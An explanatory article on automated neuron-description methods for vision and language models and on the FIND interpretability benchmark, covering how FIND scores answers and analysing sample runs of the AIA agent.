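# Automated interpretability agents for vision models and function description

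## Neurons and how they were labelled before agents (2017 to 2023)

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. An automated interpretability agent is a language model that runs experiments on another AI system. A researcher gives the agent one part of that system, such as a single neuron. The agent chooses inputs, reads the outputs, revises its guess and writes a description of what the part does. In 2023, researchers at MIT and Northeastern University tested an early text-only agent on FIND, a benchmark of functions whose behavior is already known. MAIA, an agent that makes and edits images to test a neuron, followed in 2024.

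Both grew out of earlier work without agents. From 2017 onwards, computer scientists wrote programs that label each neuron in a network with a word or a sentence. This is passive labelling, meaning that the program describes a component from a fixed set of inputs and outputs and cannot try new ones.

### Units, activations and exemplars

A unit, or neuron, is one component of a network that returns a number, called its activation, for each input. In a language model, a neuron returns one activation for every token (a word or a piece of one). Most of the early work studied convolutional networks, a kind of image model in which a unit applies the same small filter at every position of the picture. The unit therefore returns a grid of activations, called an activation map, which shows both where and how strongly it responded. The network under investigation is called the subject model.

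Some units detect recognisable objects. In *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), for example, unit 13 of a scene classifier detects table lamps and unit 246 of an object classifier detects bicycle wheels. To find out what a unit detects, researchers usually run a large image collection through the subject model and look at the images that activate the unit most, which are called its exemplars.

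Many units respond to more than one concept. One neuron that Hernandez and colleagues examined for *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. Researchers call such units polysemantic, and any method that returns one short label has trouble describing them.

One-sentence descriptions of units are useful because nobody can inspect every unit. GPT-2 XL, a language model of modest size, has 307,200 neurons in the layers that researchers usually study. Descriptions let a person search a network by topic. Hernandez and colleagues used theirs to look for face-sensitive units in models whose training photographs had blurred faces. They also found units in an image classifier that responded to written text that happened to correlate with the class labels, and deleting those units made the classifier more robust. In 2023, OpenAI hoped that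 looking inside a model might eventually reveal biased shortcuts or deception that its outputs do not show.

All this assumes that a single unit is a sensible thing to describe. Bau and colleagues tested the assumption on a layer of 256 units by applying a random rotation, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units. The rotated layer carries the same information, but the number of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. The rotation should have made no difference if meaningful directions were spread evenly through the layer, so individual units do merit some special attention, at least in that network.

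### Overlap with labelled concepts

Network Dissection, the method of that 2017 paper, measures how well each unit outlines some object in a picture. The paper merged five existing image collections into one, Broden, in which human annotators had marked concepts such as objects, parts, materials and textures, most of them pixel by pixel. The method runs every Broden image through the subject model and records each unit's activation maps.

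For a unit $k$ they set a threshold $T_k$ so high that only 0.5% of all activations, over every position in every image, exceed it. They enlarged each activation map to the size of the picture and kept the region above the threshold. That region is the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$, for the image $x$. Annotators had already supplied a second mask, $L_c(x)$, showing where concept $c$ appears. The score is the intersection of the two masks divided by their union, summed over the dataset:

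$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A score of 1 would mean that the unit activates on all of the concept's pixels and nowhere else. Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector if its score passed 0.04, which is lenient. For example, if a unit's masks cover 1,000 pixels and the lamps in the dataset cover 3,000, an overlap of 154 pixels is enough. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. When a unit passed for several concepts, they kept only the one with the highest score. This last step discards evidence of polysemanticity.

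Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, checked the labels. They saw 15 image patches for each unit and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the network's deepest convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. Broden had too few words for the simple colours and textures that early layers detect, and the method can only return concepts that are in its dataset.

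### Captions and word lists

MILAN, the method that Hernandez and colleagues published in January 2022, removes the fixed list of concepts and writes free text. Its starting point is the set of exemplars. In principle that set contains every input on which the activation $f_i(x)$ of unit $i$ exceeds a threshold $\eta_i$:

$$E_i = \{x : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$$

Each unit was represented by a set of exemplars $E$, the 15 images that activated it most strongly, with the active region marked in each. For about 20,000 units from seven vision models, three people per unit described what the marked regions had in common. A captioning model trained on the resulting 60,000 or so answers estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would give description $d$ to exemplars $E$. A second model, trained only on the text of the answers, estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would give that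 description regardless of the unit.

A captioner on its own drifts towards safe, general phrases. MILAN corrects for this by favouring descriptions that are likely for these exemplars and unlikely in general:

$$\mathrm{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E_i) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

With $\lambda = 1$ this is the pointwise mutual information between description and exemplars. One of the paper's examples is a unit that fires on grass near animals. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the captioner gives "animals" 0.10 and "grass near animals" 0.04, while their general probabilities are 0.05 and 0.0001. The captioner alone would choose "animals". With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value used in the paper, the scores are about −1.70 and −1.38, so the more specific phrase is chosen. Setting $\lambda = 1$ produced clumsy English, because it penalises common words such as "the". For the same reason, the paper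 scored only 50 candidates, all of which the captioner already rated as probable.

MILAN's descriptions of units in an AlexNet ImageNet classifier, which it had not seen in training, scored 0.38 against human descriptions on BERTScore, a measure of text similarity. The plain captioner scored 0.34 and Network Dissection 0.24. On one of the other three networks, MILAN beat the captioner by only 0.01. Hernandez and colleagues called these comparisons a sanity check, not proof of usefulness, and reported some of MILAN's failures. It mislabelled brass instruments as noodle dishes, and its description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes.

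*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) labels units without human annotation. It uses CLIP, a pair of image and text encoders trained to place a picture and its caption close together as vectors. The method takes any $N$ unlabelled images and any list of $M$ words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP encodes the images as vectors $I_i$ and the words as vectors $T_j$, and the products $P_{i,j} = I_i \cdot T_j$ form a table with one row per image and one column per word. Each column measures how strongly each image matches that word. The subject model then processes the same images, and the unit's average activations on them form another column, $q_k$. The unit's label is the word whose column best matches $q_k$.

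The results depend heavily on how "best matches" is defined. Cosine similarity did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to the many images that barely activate the unit. The best of the four measures tested focuses on images that probably belong to the set that activates the unit most, and like MILAN it subtracts a penalty for words that fit everything.

CLIP-Dissect labels five layers of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng tested its accuracy on the classifier's output layer, where each neuron stands for one class and the class name is its correct description. The similarity between predicted label and class name was 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.30 for Network Dissection and 0.28 for MILAN. When the word list included the class names, CLIP-Dissect's score rose to 0.97, so most of its error on this test came from the vocabulary. Neurons in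 the hidden layers, where descriptions are wanted, have no known correct descriptions, so Oikarinen and Weng relied on people, who judged the label a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

### GPT-4 explains and simulates

In May 2023, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to language models, using GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI's team ran 60,000 text excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, picked the five excerpts that contained its highest activations. GPT-4 received these as a list of tokens with the activation beside each, and wrote a short explanation. A typical explanation, reproduced by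 InfoQ (2023), was "find phrases related to community".

The new step was scoring the explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, received only the explanation and some further excerpts, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so a perfect explanation given to a perfect simulator would score 1.

Most explanations scored far below that. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reuses the data, reports an average score of 0.15, at which the predictions account for about 2% of the variation in a neuron's activity. About 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, scored above 0.8, and OpenAI said in its announcement that most of these were not very interesting. Scores fell in deeper layers and in larger subject models, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of human contractors. The low scores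 were partly due to the neurons themselves. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that when the team searched one layer for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that would be easy to explain, the average score there rose from 0.147 to 0.718.

Prompt wording explains little of the shortfall. Lee and colleagues replaced the token-by-token list with the plain excerpt and a note of its most activating words, which cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the format made no significant difference, because GPT-4 could already read the evidence in either format and both contained the same few excerpts.

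A correlation between predicted and real activations is also a limited kind of success. It shows that the explanation goes along with the neuron's behaviour on ordinary text. Whether the neuron matters to the model's output is a separate matter, and settling it takes an intervention: change the neuron and watch the output. Bills and colleagues had such a test. They replaced the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's predictions moved, compared with the movement when they replaced the activations with a constant average $\mu$. Atkinson and Feucht write the score as

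$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{JSD}(m(x, n{=}s(x)) \,\|\, m(x))]}{\mathbb{E}_x[\mathrm{JSD}(m(x, n{=}\mu) \,\|\, m(x))]}$$

where $m(x)$ is the model's distribution over next tokens, $s(x)$ the simulated activation of neuron $n$, and JSD the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, which the authors averaged over tokens. A value of 1 means that the simulated neuron can stand in for the real one without any effect on the output, and 0 that it does no better than the constant. This test was expensive, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

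The correlation score also drew criticism. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) proposed setting a neuron to the value it takes on a different input and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. OpenAI's explanations, including the best-scoring ones, did poorly in the paper's audit. Explanations that are too broad can also score well. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", for which the explanation "fires on the word stop" still earns a high correlation.

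Even so, later work kept using the recipe on newer models. Passive labelling takes little compute per unit, which helps when a large network has many units. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes features of a vision-language model from at most five top samples and a single call to a language model, then checks the description on held-out samples. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies the explain-and-simulate loop to a vision model. Its explainer, the 2026 open model Gemma4-12b, receives captions of image patches, each with an activation from 0 to 10.

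### What exemplars cannot settle

Suppose a unit in an image classifier fires on bow ties, but the image collection contains bow ties only in its many portraits of dogs. Every exemplar then shows a dog wearing a bow tie, and the evidence fits equally well whether the unit detects bow ties, dogs in bow ties, or anything fastened round a dog's neck.

The four methods would fail in different ways. Network Dissection would label the neuron "dog" or "neck" if Broden had no bow ties. MILAN's captioner would describe dogs, or dogs in bow ties, depending on how tightly the marked regions enclosed the neck. CLIP-Dissect uses the whole collection, so a bare-necked dog with a low activation would count against "dog". A simulator like OpenAI's could correctly predict the neuron's activation on every image in the collection from the wrong description. No scoring rule can fix this, because the collection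 has no image of a bow tie without a dog, which is needed to distinguish "bow ties" from "dogs in bow ties".

Someone who can edit a picture can make that image. Each candidate description predicts a response to each edit:

| Image | If the unit detects bow ties | If it detects dogs in bow ties | If it detects anything round a dog's neck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in a bow tie (the exemplars) | high | high | high |
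| Same dog, bow tie erased | low | low | low |
| Same dog, plain collar instead | low | low | high |
| Cat in the same bow tie | high | low | low |

The images in the first two rows do not distinguish the candidates, but the activations on the third and fourth would leave at most one. A good investigator therefore has to think of the rival descriptions first and then choose inputs for which they predict different activations. If all three descriptions fail, the investigator needs a fourth and another round of images. Interpretability agents were meant to carry out this process. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contrasts earlier systems, which caption pre-selected pairs of inputs and outputs, with its own agent, which generates the data itself and updates its hypotheses as the results come in.

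Editing an input image is also an intervention, but it shows what causes the unit to fire. OpenAI's replacement test instead changes the unit's activation to show how the unit affects the rest of the network. The bow-tie experiment tests only what causes the unit to fire, so a description based on it would cover only that.

Explanations based only on a neuron's highest-activating exemplars are also easy to manipulate, according to two 2023 studies cited in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024).

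Two methods of 2023 had already taken a step towards experiment. OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to an explanation and then revising the explanation in light of the neuron's response to them. The company also wrote that it would like models to form, test and refine hypotheses as a human researcher does. The other method was SASC, short for Summarize and Score, by Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*. It needs only black-box access, meaning the ability to submit inputs and read outputs. GPT-3 summarises the three-word phrases that excite a text module most and proposes five explanations. It then writes new sentences that fit each explanation and others that do not, and SASC keeps the explanation with the largest difference in response:

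$$\text{score} = \mathbb{E}[f(\mathit{Text}^{+}) - f(\mathit{Text}^{-})]$$

This score is measured in standard deviations of the module's response $f$ over ordinary text. SASC tests on fresh inputs, but only once, and compares them with unrelated text. For the bow-tie unit, "dogs in bow ties" would easily pass such a test, since pictures of dogs in bow ties excite the unit and unrelated pictures do not, and the score would give no reason to try the cat.

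### Small tests with known answers

Nobody could tell how well any of these methods described hidden units, because the correct descriptions were unknown. Researchers can avoid this problem by building the component themselves, so that they know its correct description (the ground truth) in advance. By mid-2023 there had been two small attempts at this in the language domain.

Bills and colleagues wrote 19 "neuron puzzles", artificial patterns of activation over text, each handmade to match a chosen role. Lee and colleagues tested their prompt formats on all 19 and measured how close each explanation came to the true one. With GPT-4, the original format scored 0.856 and the best new one 0.866, but even poor formats scored above 0.84. Lee and colleagues described the differences as borderline statistically significant and attributed this to the small number of puzzles.

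Singh and colleagues built 54 synthetic modules. Each has a topic, for example "related to math", and returns a higher number the closer a text lies to that topic in the space of a text-embedding model. SASC recovered the topic for 88% of them, against 75% for the same summariser without the step that scores candidates on new text. SASC's rate dropped to about 67% with a less relevant corpus to draw phrases from, or with heavy noise added to the module. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that these rates are too high, since the phrases came from the collection of datasets that had supplied the topics. SASC's wrong answers were often close to the topic, but for a module whose topic was ungrammatical text it returned "language".

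Every module in that set responds to one topic that a few words can name, with no exception hidden in part of its range. FIND, which Schwettmann and colleagues released in September 2023 with more than 2,000 functions, includes some that have such exceptions and some that combine two unrelated topics, as the unit for dog faces and cupcakes does.

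## FIND: a benchmark of functions whose answers are known (2023)

FIND (Function INterpretation and Description) extends the approach of the neuron puzzles and synthetic modules to a much larger and more varied set of functions, each a small program that stands in for part of a network. Gordon (2024) explains in *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, MIT's own account of the project, that the benchmark was created because real units lack known descriptions.

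Researchers could instead compare an agent's answers with descriptions that human experts have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using six published analyses of language models. Three of the paper's authors had also worked on FIND. One analysis described an attention head, a component that draws information from other tokens in the text, as attending to the previous token. On 150 fresh text excerpts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Claude Opus 4.1, which powered their agent, also showed signs of having memorised at least one of the analyses. Agreement with published descriptions can therefore be a misleading measure of an agent's accuracy, because the descriptions may be wrong or the model may have memorised them. Functions generated by a program avoid both problems while they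 are new, but FIND's code has been public since 2023, so a more recent model could have been trained on it.

Each FIND function is a separate Python script. The system under test, which the paper calls the interpreter, has only black-box access to the script. After its experiments it writes a description and, for functions on numbers and strings, a piece of code meant to reproduce the behaviour. The benchmark has 2,275 functions in all:

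| Kind of function | Number | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | a number | a number |
| String | 1,000 | a string of letters | another string |
| Single concept | 140 | a word | a value from 0 to 1 |
| Pair of concepts | 60 | a word | a value from 0 to 1 |
| Factual relation | 75 | a word | a fact, or "undefined" |

### Numbers and strings

Eighty-five percent of the numeric functions start from a single formula with randomly chosen parameters, such as a straight line, an absolute value, a square root or a sine wave. Schwettmann and colleagues included them because trained networks compute such functions. For example, earlier work had found a toy transformer that used trigonometry to do modular arithmetic.

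The other 15% are compositions, which add or multiply two simpler functions. This is one of them:

$$f(x) = (-4.5x^4 - 0.7x^3 - 2.6x^2 + 0.4x + 3.9)\,(-25.3\,r(x) + 5.2)$$

Here $r(x)$ equals $x$ for positive numbers and $0.3x$ otherwise. The interpreter gets only inputs and their outputs, such as −1, 0 and 1 giving about −37.1, 20.3 and 70.4, and has to work out that there are two factors and a bend at zero.

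Observation noise affects another 15%. The script adds a random number to each output, so a line becomes $ax + b + \epsilon$ and the same input gives different answers on different runs. The noise may follow a normal, uniform or Poisson distribution. An interpreter can average it out by repeating inputs, which the prompt allows. Poisson noise is never negative, though, so averaging recovers the function shifted upwards.

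A further 15% have a corrupted interval, a stretch of inputs on which the script ignores the formula and returns values close to the function's overall mean. One end of the interval lies between −100 and 100, and the interval is either 5 to 20 units wide or runs to infinity. In some functions, the values outside the interval are corrupted instead. If $|x|$ were corrupted from 30 to 40, for example, it would climb to 30, jump to about 64 (its mean between −128 and 128, the range in which interpreters may test), stay there, and drop back to 40. An interpreter that samples every 25 units has a 60% chance of missing an interval 10 units wide.

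The last complication is that some functions are approximations. For 15% of the functions, Schwettmann and colleagues trained a two-layer neural network to imitate the formula on 10,000 points between −100 and 100, and the interpreter queries the network. These are the numeric functions most like a real model, because a formula describes something learned from data only approximately. Over a fifth of the range the interpreter can query lies outside the training interval, where the network's output eventually follows a straight line, whatever the original formula does.

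String functions have no noise or corruption. Their operations include reversing a word, capitalising it, replacing one letter with another, and moving the last letter one step along the alphabet (abc becomes abd), which comes from cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's copycat puzzles. About 30% of the functions apply one operation and 70% apply two in a row. For example, a function that reverses a word and then replaces "a" with "b" turns "apple" into "elppb". The benchmark leaves out pairs that cancel, such as reversing twice.

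### A language model in place of the neuron

FIND uses Vicuna-13B, a 2023 chat model derived from Meta's LLaMA, for its functions on words, because no formula decides whether a word like "scooter" is related to road transport. When the interpreter submits a word, the script puts it in a prompt that the interpreter never sees. The prompt tells Vicuna to return 1 if the word is related to a given concept and 0 otherwise.

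A bare 1 or 0 would be a poor imitation of a neuron, whose activation varies by degree. The script instead reads Vicuna's logits, the raw scores that a language model assigns to each possible next token, and compares those for "1" and "0":

$$s = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}, \qquad p_i = e^{\mathrm{logit}_i}$$

If the two logits are equal, $s$ is 0.5. If the logit for "1" is 2 higher, $s$ is about 0.88. When the concept is road transport, the function returns 0.978 for "car", 0.535 for "scooter", 0.415 for "bicycle", 0.129 for "train" and 0.0004 for "boat".

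The 140 concepts come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and range from "science" to "lighthouses". To check that the modules behave as intended, Schwettmann and colleagues collected ten related words per concept from people and ran each module on them. The mean output was 0.85, compared with 0.08 on ten distractors per concept, which were words people had supplied for other concepts.

Some modules perform worse than the averages. The hiking module averaged only 0.38 on its related words, and the modules for proteins and lighthouses averaged 0.40 and 0.49. The linguistics module averaged 0.46 on distractors. The module for "the relationship of an element to its class" averaged 0.71 on distractors and 0.89 on its related words. All 140 modules scored higher on related words than on distractors, but an interpreter that correctly guesses "hiking" and tests it on ten related words may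 see mostly low scores and abandon the guess.

FIND uses a language model, Vicuna, to simulate the neuron. The official answer is the concept in Vicuna's instruction, but the function computes whatever Vicuna associates with that concept, and the two can differ. The paper's ethics statement gives the example of a mathematics module that might respond more to "men" than to "women". An interpreter that noticed this would be right about the function, but FIND's scoring would give it no credit for the finding.

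For the 60 pairs, which imitate polysemantic neurons, the instruction is to return 1 if the word relates to either of two concepts, such as "time and duration" or "winter sports". The published averages cover only the single concepts, so they don't directly show how reliably Vicuna handles two at once.

Factual relations imitate parts of language models that store facts. Vicuna receives a country and returns its capital, or a gemstone and returns its colour. An input of the wrong kind gives "undefined". There are 25 such relations, each with one clean version and two versions that contain an exception, for a total of 75 functions. One version of the country-to-capital relation returns "undefined" for countries in Asia, and another does so for countries in South America. Another function guesses a person's likely gender from their name unless the name begins with T. The exceptions stand in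 for biases that a real model might pick up from its training data, such as working well on all but one group of inputs.

Vicuna applied the relations correctly to 91.2% of test inputs, so roughly one answer in eleven was wrong even without an exception to cause it. A single strange output is therefore weak evidence that the interpreter has found the corrupted region, and the interpreter has to try several neighbouring inputs.

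### How FIND marks an answer

FIND runs the interpreter's code for a numeric function, $g$, against the true function $f$ over the range from −128 to 128 and computes a normalised squared error:

$$\mathrm{NMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]}$$

A value below 0.1 counts as success, which allows a good deal of inaccuracy. If the true function is $10x$, any slope between 6.9 and 13.1 passes. The error is squared and then divided by the function's average square, so the largest outputs affect it most. In the composed function above, outputs for large negative numbers are about 0.3 times the size of those for large positive numbers. Code that was exactly right for positive numbers and returned 0 for all negative ones would pass, with an error of about 0.083.

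An interpreter can also succeed without finding the corrupted interval. Suppose $|x|$ is corrupted from −10 to 10, which is the widest bounded interval (20 units) in the position where missing it adds the most error. An interpreter that answers $|x|$ gets an error of about 0.05, so it succeeds despite missing the one feature that made the function hard. Missing an interval that runs to infinity could add much more error. The prompt asks for the interval's bounds, so users can check them separately, but the main score does not require the interpreter to identify them.

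For string functions, the code's output must match the true output character for character on ten test inputs, with no credit for near misses. The test can still miss an error if none of the inputs triggers it. For example, if a function replaces "q" with "x" and none of the ten strings contains a "q", code without that step matches on all of them.

Descriptions in words are harder to score. Schwettmann and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to grade how well a description matched the true one, but it treated "related to transportation" and "related to road transportation" as the same. They then adopted what they call a unit test, in which a judge, itself a language model, receives the interpreter's description and three input-output pairs. One pair comes from the true function and two come from other FIND functions of the same type. The judge picks the pair that fits the description. For "maps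 countries to their capitals", the pairs might be Germany and Berlin, Germany and Europe, and ruby and red. For concept modules the judge sees only words, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU" for a Greek mythology module. Each function has ten such tests, and random guessing is right a third of the time.

The unit test is more sensitive than direct grading only when a distractor fits the vague description but not the exact one. For the road transport module, "transport" is a wrong answer that should lose marks, but it loses them only when a distractor also concerns transport. By a rough count, 8 of the other 139 single concepts do, including rail transport, aircraft and sailing. If FIND draws distractors evenly from all 139, about one test in nine includes one of these 8, so the vague answer would usually score above 0.9.

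A description that omits an exception can still score 0.8 or better, because only two of the ten tests for a relation with an exception come from the corrupted region. Schwettmann and colleagues found that their agent almost never detected the exceptions, yet its descriptions of relations with exceptions scored slightly higher than its descriptions of clean ones. They suggest adding more tests from the corrupted region for anyone who cares about detecting it.

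The paper also colours its example descriptions green when the unit-test score is above chance. With ten tests, that takes at least four correct answers, which a judge guessing at random would get 44% of the time. An average over many functions is more reliable, because random guessing would then score close to one third.

### The judge

Schwettmann and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-13B as the judge because GPT-4 was expensive and OpenAI retires old versions, which would have made scores impossible to reproduce. GPT-4 would otherwise have been a reasonable judge, since it chose the right pair in 90% of tests for strings, 96% for concepts and 95% for relations when given the true descriptions. Vicuna-13B scored 35% to 40% before fine-tuning, barely above chance, and between 96% and 99.8% afterwards.

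Gordon calls the result a "third-party" model, which overstates its independence. The judge is based on the same version of Vicuna that simulates the neurons, so a quirk in how Vicuna relates words could affect both the function's output and the judge's scoring. Its 30,000 training examples came from FIND's own string functions and word modules, so its near-perfect accuracy on the true descriptions partly reflects material it had already seen. GPT-4 wrote those descriptions from the functions' code and was also one of the interpreters being tested, so the judge may have learned to handle GPT-4's phrasing better than that of other models.

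The best evidence that these worries are minor comes from a comparison with people. On 25 concept modules and 25 relations, three Mechanical Turk workers took the same tests as the judge, using descriptions that GPT-4 had produced as an interpreter. The rank correlation between human and judge scores across functions was 0.90 for concepts and 0.89 for relations. The averages were also close:

| Average score for GPT-4's descriptions | Concepts | Relations |
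|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.660 | 0.715 |
| Human workers | 0.708 | 0.700 |

The agreement is good, and the judge was stricter than the workers on concepts. This supports using the judge on word modules and on GPT-4's descriptions. It doesn't show how the judge treats other models' wording, and the workers did not mark string functions, because these may require more than common knowledge. The agreement also doesn't make the tests less lenient, because the workers chose from the same three options.

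### What FIND copies from real networks and what it leaves out

FIND's functions include complications modeled on those found in trained networks, where some neurons respond to two unrelated things, some modules store facts, and models can fail on one part of their domain. An interpreter that cannot find such features in a function of one variable is unlikely to find them in a neuron. Schwettmann and colleagues describe FIND only as a test of necessary but not sufficient capabilities, and say the real test is whether a method yields useful insight into real models.

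Real neurons are harder to describe than FIND functions for several reasons. FIND has no images, and its inputs are single words, numbers or short strings, whereas a language model neuron's response to a token depends on the preceding text. Every FIND function has a short correct description, apart from any effects of noise or Vicuna's habits, but many real units may not. A high score is therefore no evidence that an agent would recognise a neuron that has no such description. The functions are also not part of a larger network, so the benchmark cannot test whether an interpreter understands what a component does for the model as a whole.

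FIND is harder than ordinary practice in one respect, because an interpreter has no exemplars to start from, as a researcher studying a real neuron usually does. The interpreter has to find a word that activates the module, which is difficult when the concept is as narrow as arachnids. FIND therefore supplies an optional list of ten starting words for each word module, two related to its concept and eight unrelated.

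FIND's most important omission is that it gives no access to a function's internals. Most interpretability research works with a model's internal activations and weights, and Schwettmann and colleagues hoped to add problems that include them later. A review, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), lists FIND as the benchmark for describing what components do, alongside others that supply whole models with known internals. One way to make such a model is to compile a simple program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, so that the program determines every component's role.

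*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) combines this approach with the task of writing descriptions. Its benchmark has 84 small transformers with 163 labelled components. The models started as compiled programs and were then retrained to make their weights look more natural while keeping each component's role. An agent can read activations, switch components off and swap in values from other inputs. It can therefore test what excites a component and also, unlike any interpreter on FIND, what the component contributes to the output.

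Khan and colleagues also changed the scoring: two models from different companies, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score each description, and the lower score is used. Both models also served as agents in the study, so taking the lower score limits the effect of any bias a judge has towards its own answers. Agreement with human raters was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.76 for component descriptions, although that check covered only 17 components. The benchmark is more realistic than FIND but less varied, because its 84 models perform small algorithmic tasks such as counting and sorting, and none imitates a neuron selective for road transport.

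## The first interactive agent and what FIND revealed about it (2023)

Schwettmann and colleagues published FIND together with an agent to test on it, the Automated Interpretability Agent (AIA). The AIA is an ordinary chat model with written instructions and a single command. They built versions of it on four backbones (the language model that runs the agent), all from 2023 or earlier: GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama-2.

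### How the agent works

Each run starts with two texts. One tells the model that it can run a Python script by ending its message with a command, and that the reply will contain the output. The other describes the task. For a concept module, it explains that the function takes words and returns a value between 0 and 1, that it may respond to more than one concept, and that the model should try many kinds of words. For a numeric function, it gives the permitted range of inputs and warns that the output may be noisy, that several operations may be combined, and that the function may behave differently on some interval. The agent is therefore told which complications are possible but has to find out which are present.

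The model then writes a message, usually a line or two of reasoning followed by a command that lists several inputs. A plugin runs the function on those inputs and adds the outputs to the conversation. The model reads them and repeats the process until it gives a final answer, which must be a sentence for a concept module and must also include Python code and any interval where the function behaves abnormally for a numeric function. No person intervenes during the run, which stops automatically after the final answer. The agent's only memory is the conversation, which always stayed within GPT-4's limit of 8,000 tokens.

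Unlike SASC, which tested its explanations only once, an AIA can use the result of one test to choose the next.

### A run that nearly found the concept

Schwettmann and colleagues printed two GPT-4 runs in full. In the first, the function was the concept module for road transport, and the agent submitted 25 words in four rounds:

| Round | Words submitted | Outputs | What the agent concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
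| 1 | cat, dog, fish, tree, car, house | car 0.978, the others below 0.002 | No hypothesis yet |
| 2 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, bicycle, airplane | bicycle 0.415, the others below 0.002 | Something to do with transport |
| 3 | train, bus, boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television | bus 0.976, train 0.129, the others below 0.002 | Ground transport, specifically vehicles |
| 4 | motorcycle, scooter, helicopter, submarine, spaceship | motorcycle 0.952, scooter 0.535, helicopter and submarine about 0.001 | Vehicles for ground transport |

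The third round narrowed the search most. After two rounds, the low output for "airplane" counted against air travel, but the evidence still fit both travel over land and water and any way of getting around on the ground. The low output for "boat" then counted against travel by water, and the low outputs for "walking" and "running" against travel on foot. In the fourth round, the agent tested its new hypothesis with two vehicles that should score high and three that should score low. A method that only reads a fixed list of words could not have run these well-chosen experiments.

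The answer is still slightly wrong. A train is a ground vehicle, but it had scored 0.129, and the final description does not mention trains. Testing "tram" or "railway" would have helped to separate road transport from ground transport. The agent also never tried a road word that is not a vehicle, such as "motorway", so it had no evidence for limiting its description to vehicles. The first mistake would barely lower the description's FIND score, because few of the tests would include a railway word.

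The agent was also lucky that "car" was among the first six words it tried, because without a high output in the early rounds it would have had nothing to narrow down.

### A run that misread its own data

The second printed run concerns a numeric function built from a hyperbolic tangent, which is a smooth step:

$$f(x) = -4.5\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{5.9}(x - 5.7)\right) + 5.2$$

The function stays at 9.7 for low inputs, falls steeply around 5.7, and stays at 0.7 for high inputs. It has no noise or corrupted interval.

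The agent first tried −129, −128, 0, 128 and 129, two of which lay outside the permitted range. The outputs were 9.7, 9.7, 9.69995, 0.7 and 0.7. It then tried −110, −100, −50, 50, 100 and 110, and correctly concluded that the function switches from one level to another. The value at 0 already showed that the drop must come after 0, but the agent still submitted every integer from −50 to 50. This search was thorough but wasteful, and it located the drop precisely: the output was 8.05 at 5, 3.81 at 6, 1.23 at 7 and 0.76 at 8.

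In its final answer, the agent placed the drop between −6 and 0. Its code was equivalent to

$$g(x) = \begin{cases} 9.7 & x \le -6 \\ 9.7 - 9\left(\dfrac{x+6}{6}\right)^2 & -6 < x \le 0 \\ 0.7 & x > 0 \end{cases}$$

which disagrees with values that the agent had already seen:

| $x$ | −3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 9.70 | 9.70 | 9.67 | 8.05 | 3.81 | 1.23 |
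| Agent's code | 7.45 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The agent also reported some noise, although the two inputs it had visibly repeated, −50 and 50, returned the same value both times. It described the drop as an interval of unexpected behaviour, but the drop is part of the function's shape.

This code would still pass FIND's test. Over the 257 integers from −128 to 128, the squared errors add up to about 525 and the squares of the true values to about 12,649, so the normalised error is 0.0415, well below the threshold of 0.1. Nearly all of the error is on the integers from −5 to 6, and the agent had both flat levels right on the other 245. Code with a plain step from 9.7 to 0.7 after $x = -10$, about 15 units too early, would also pass, with an error of 0.094. An agent can therefore succeed on a numeric function by finding its rough shape, even if it gets the interesting part wrong.

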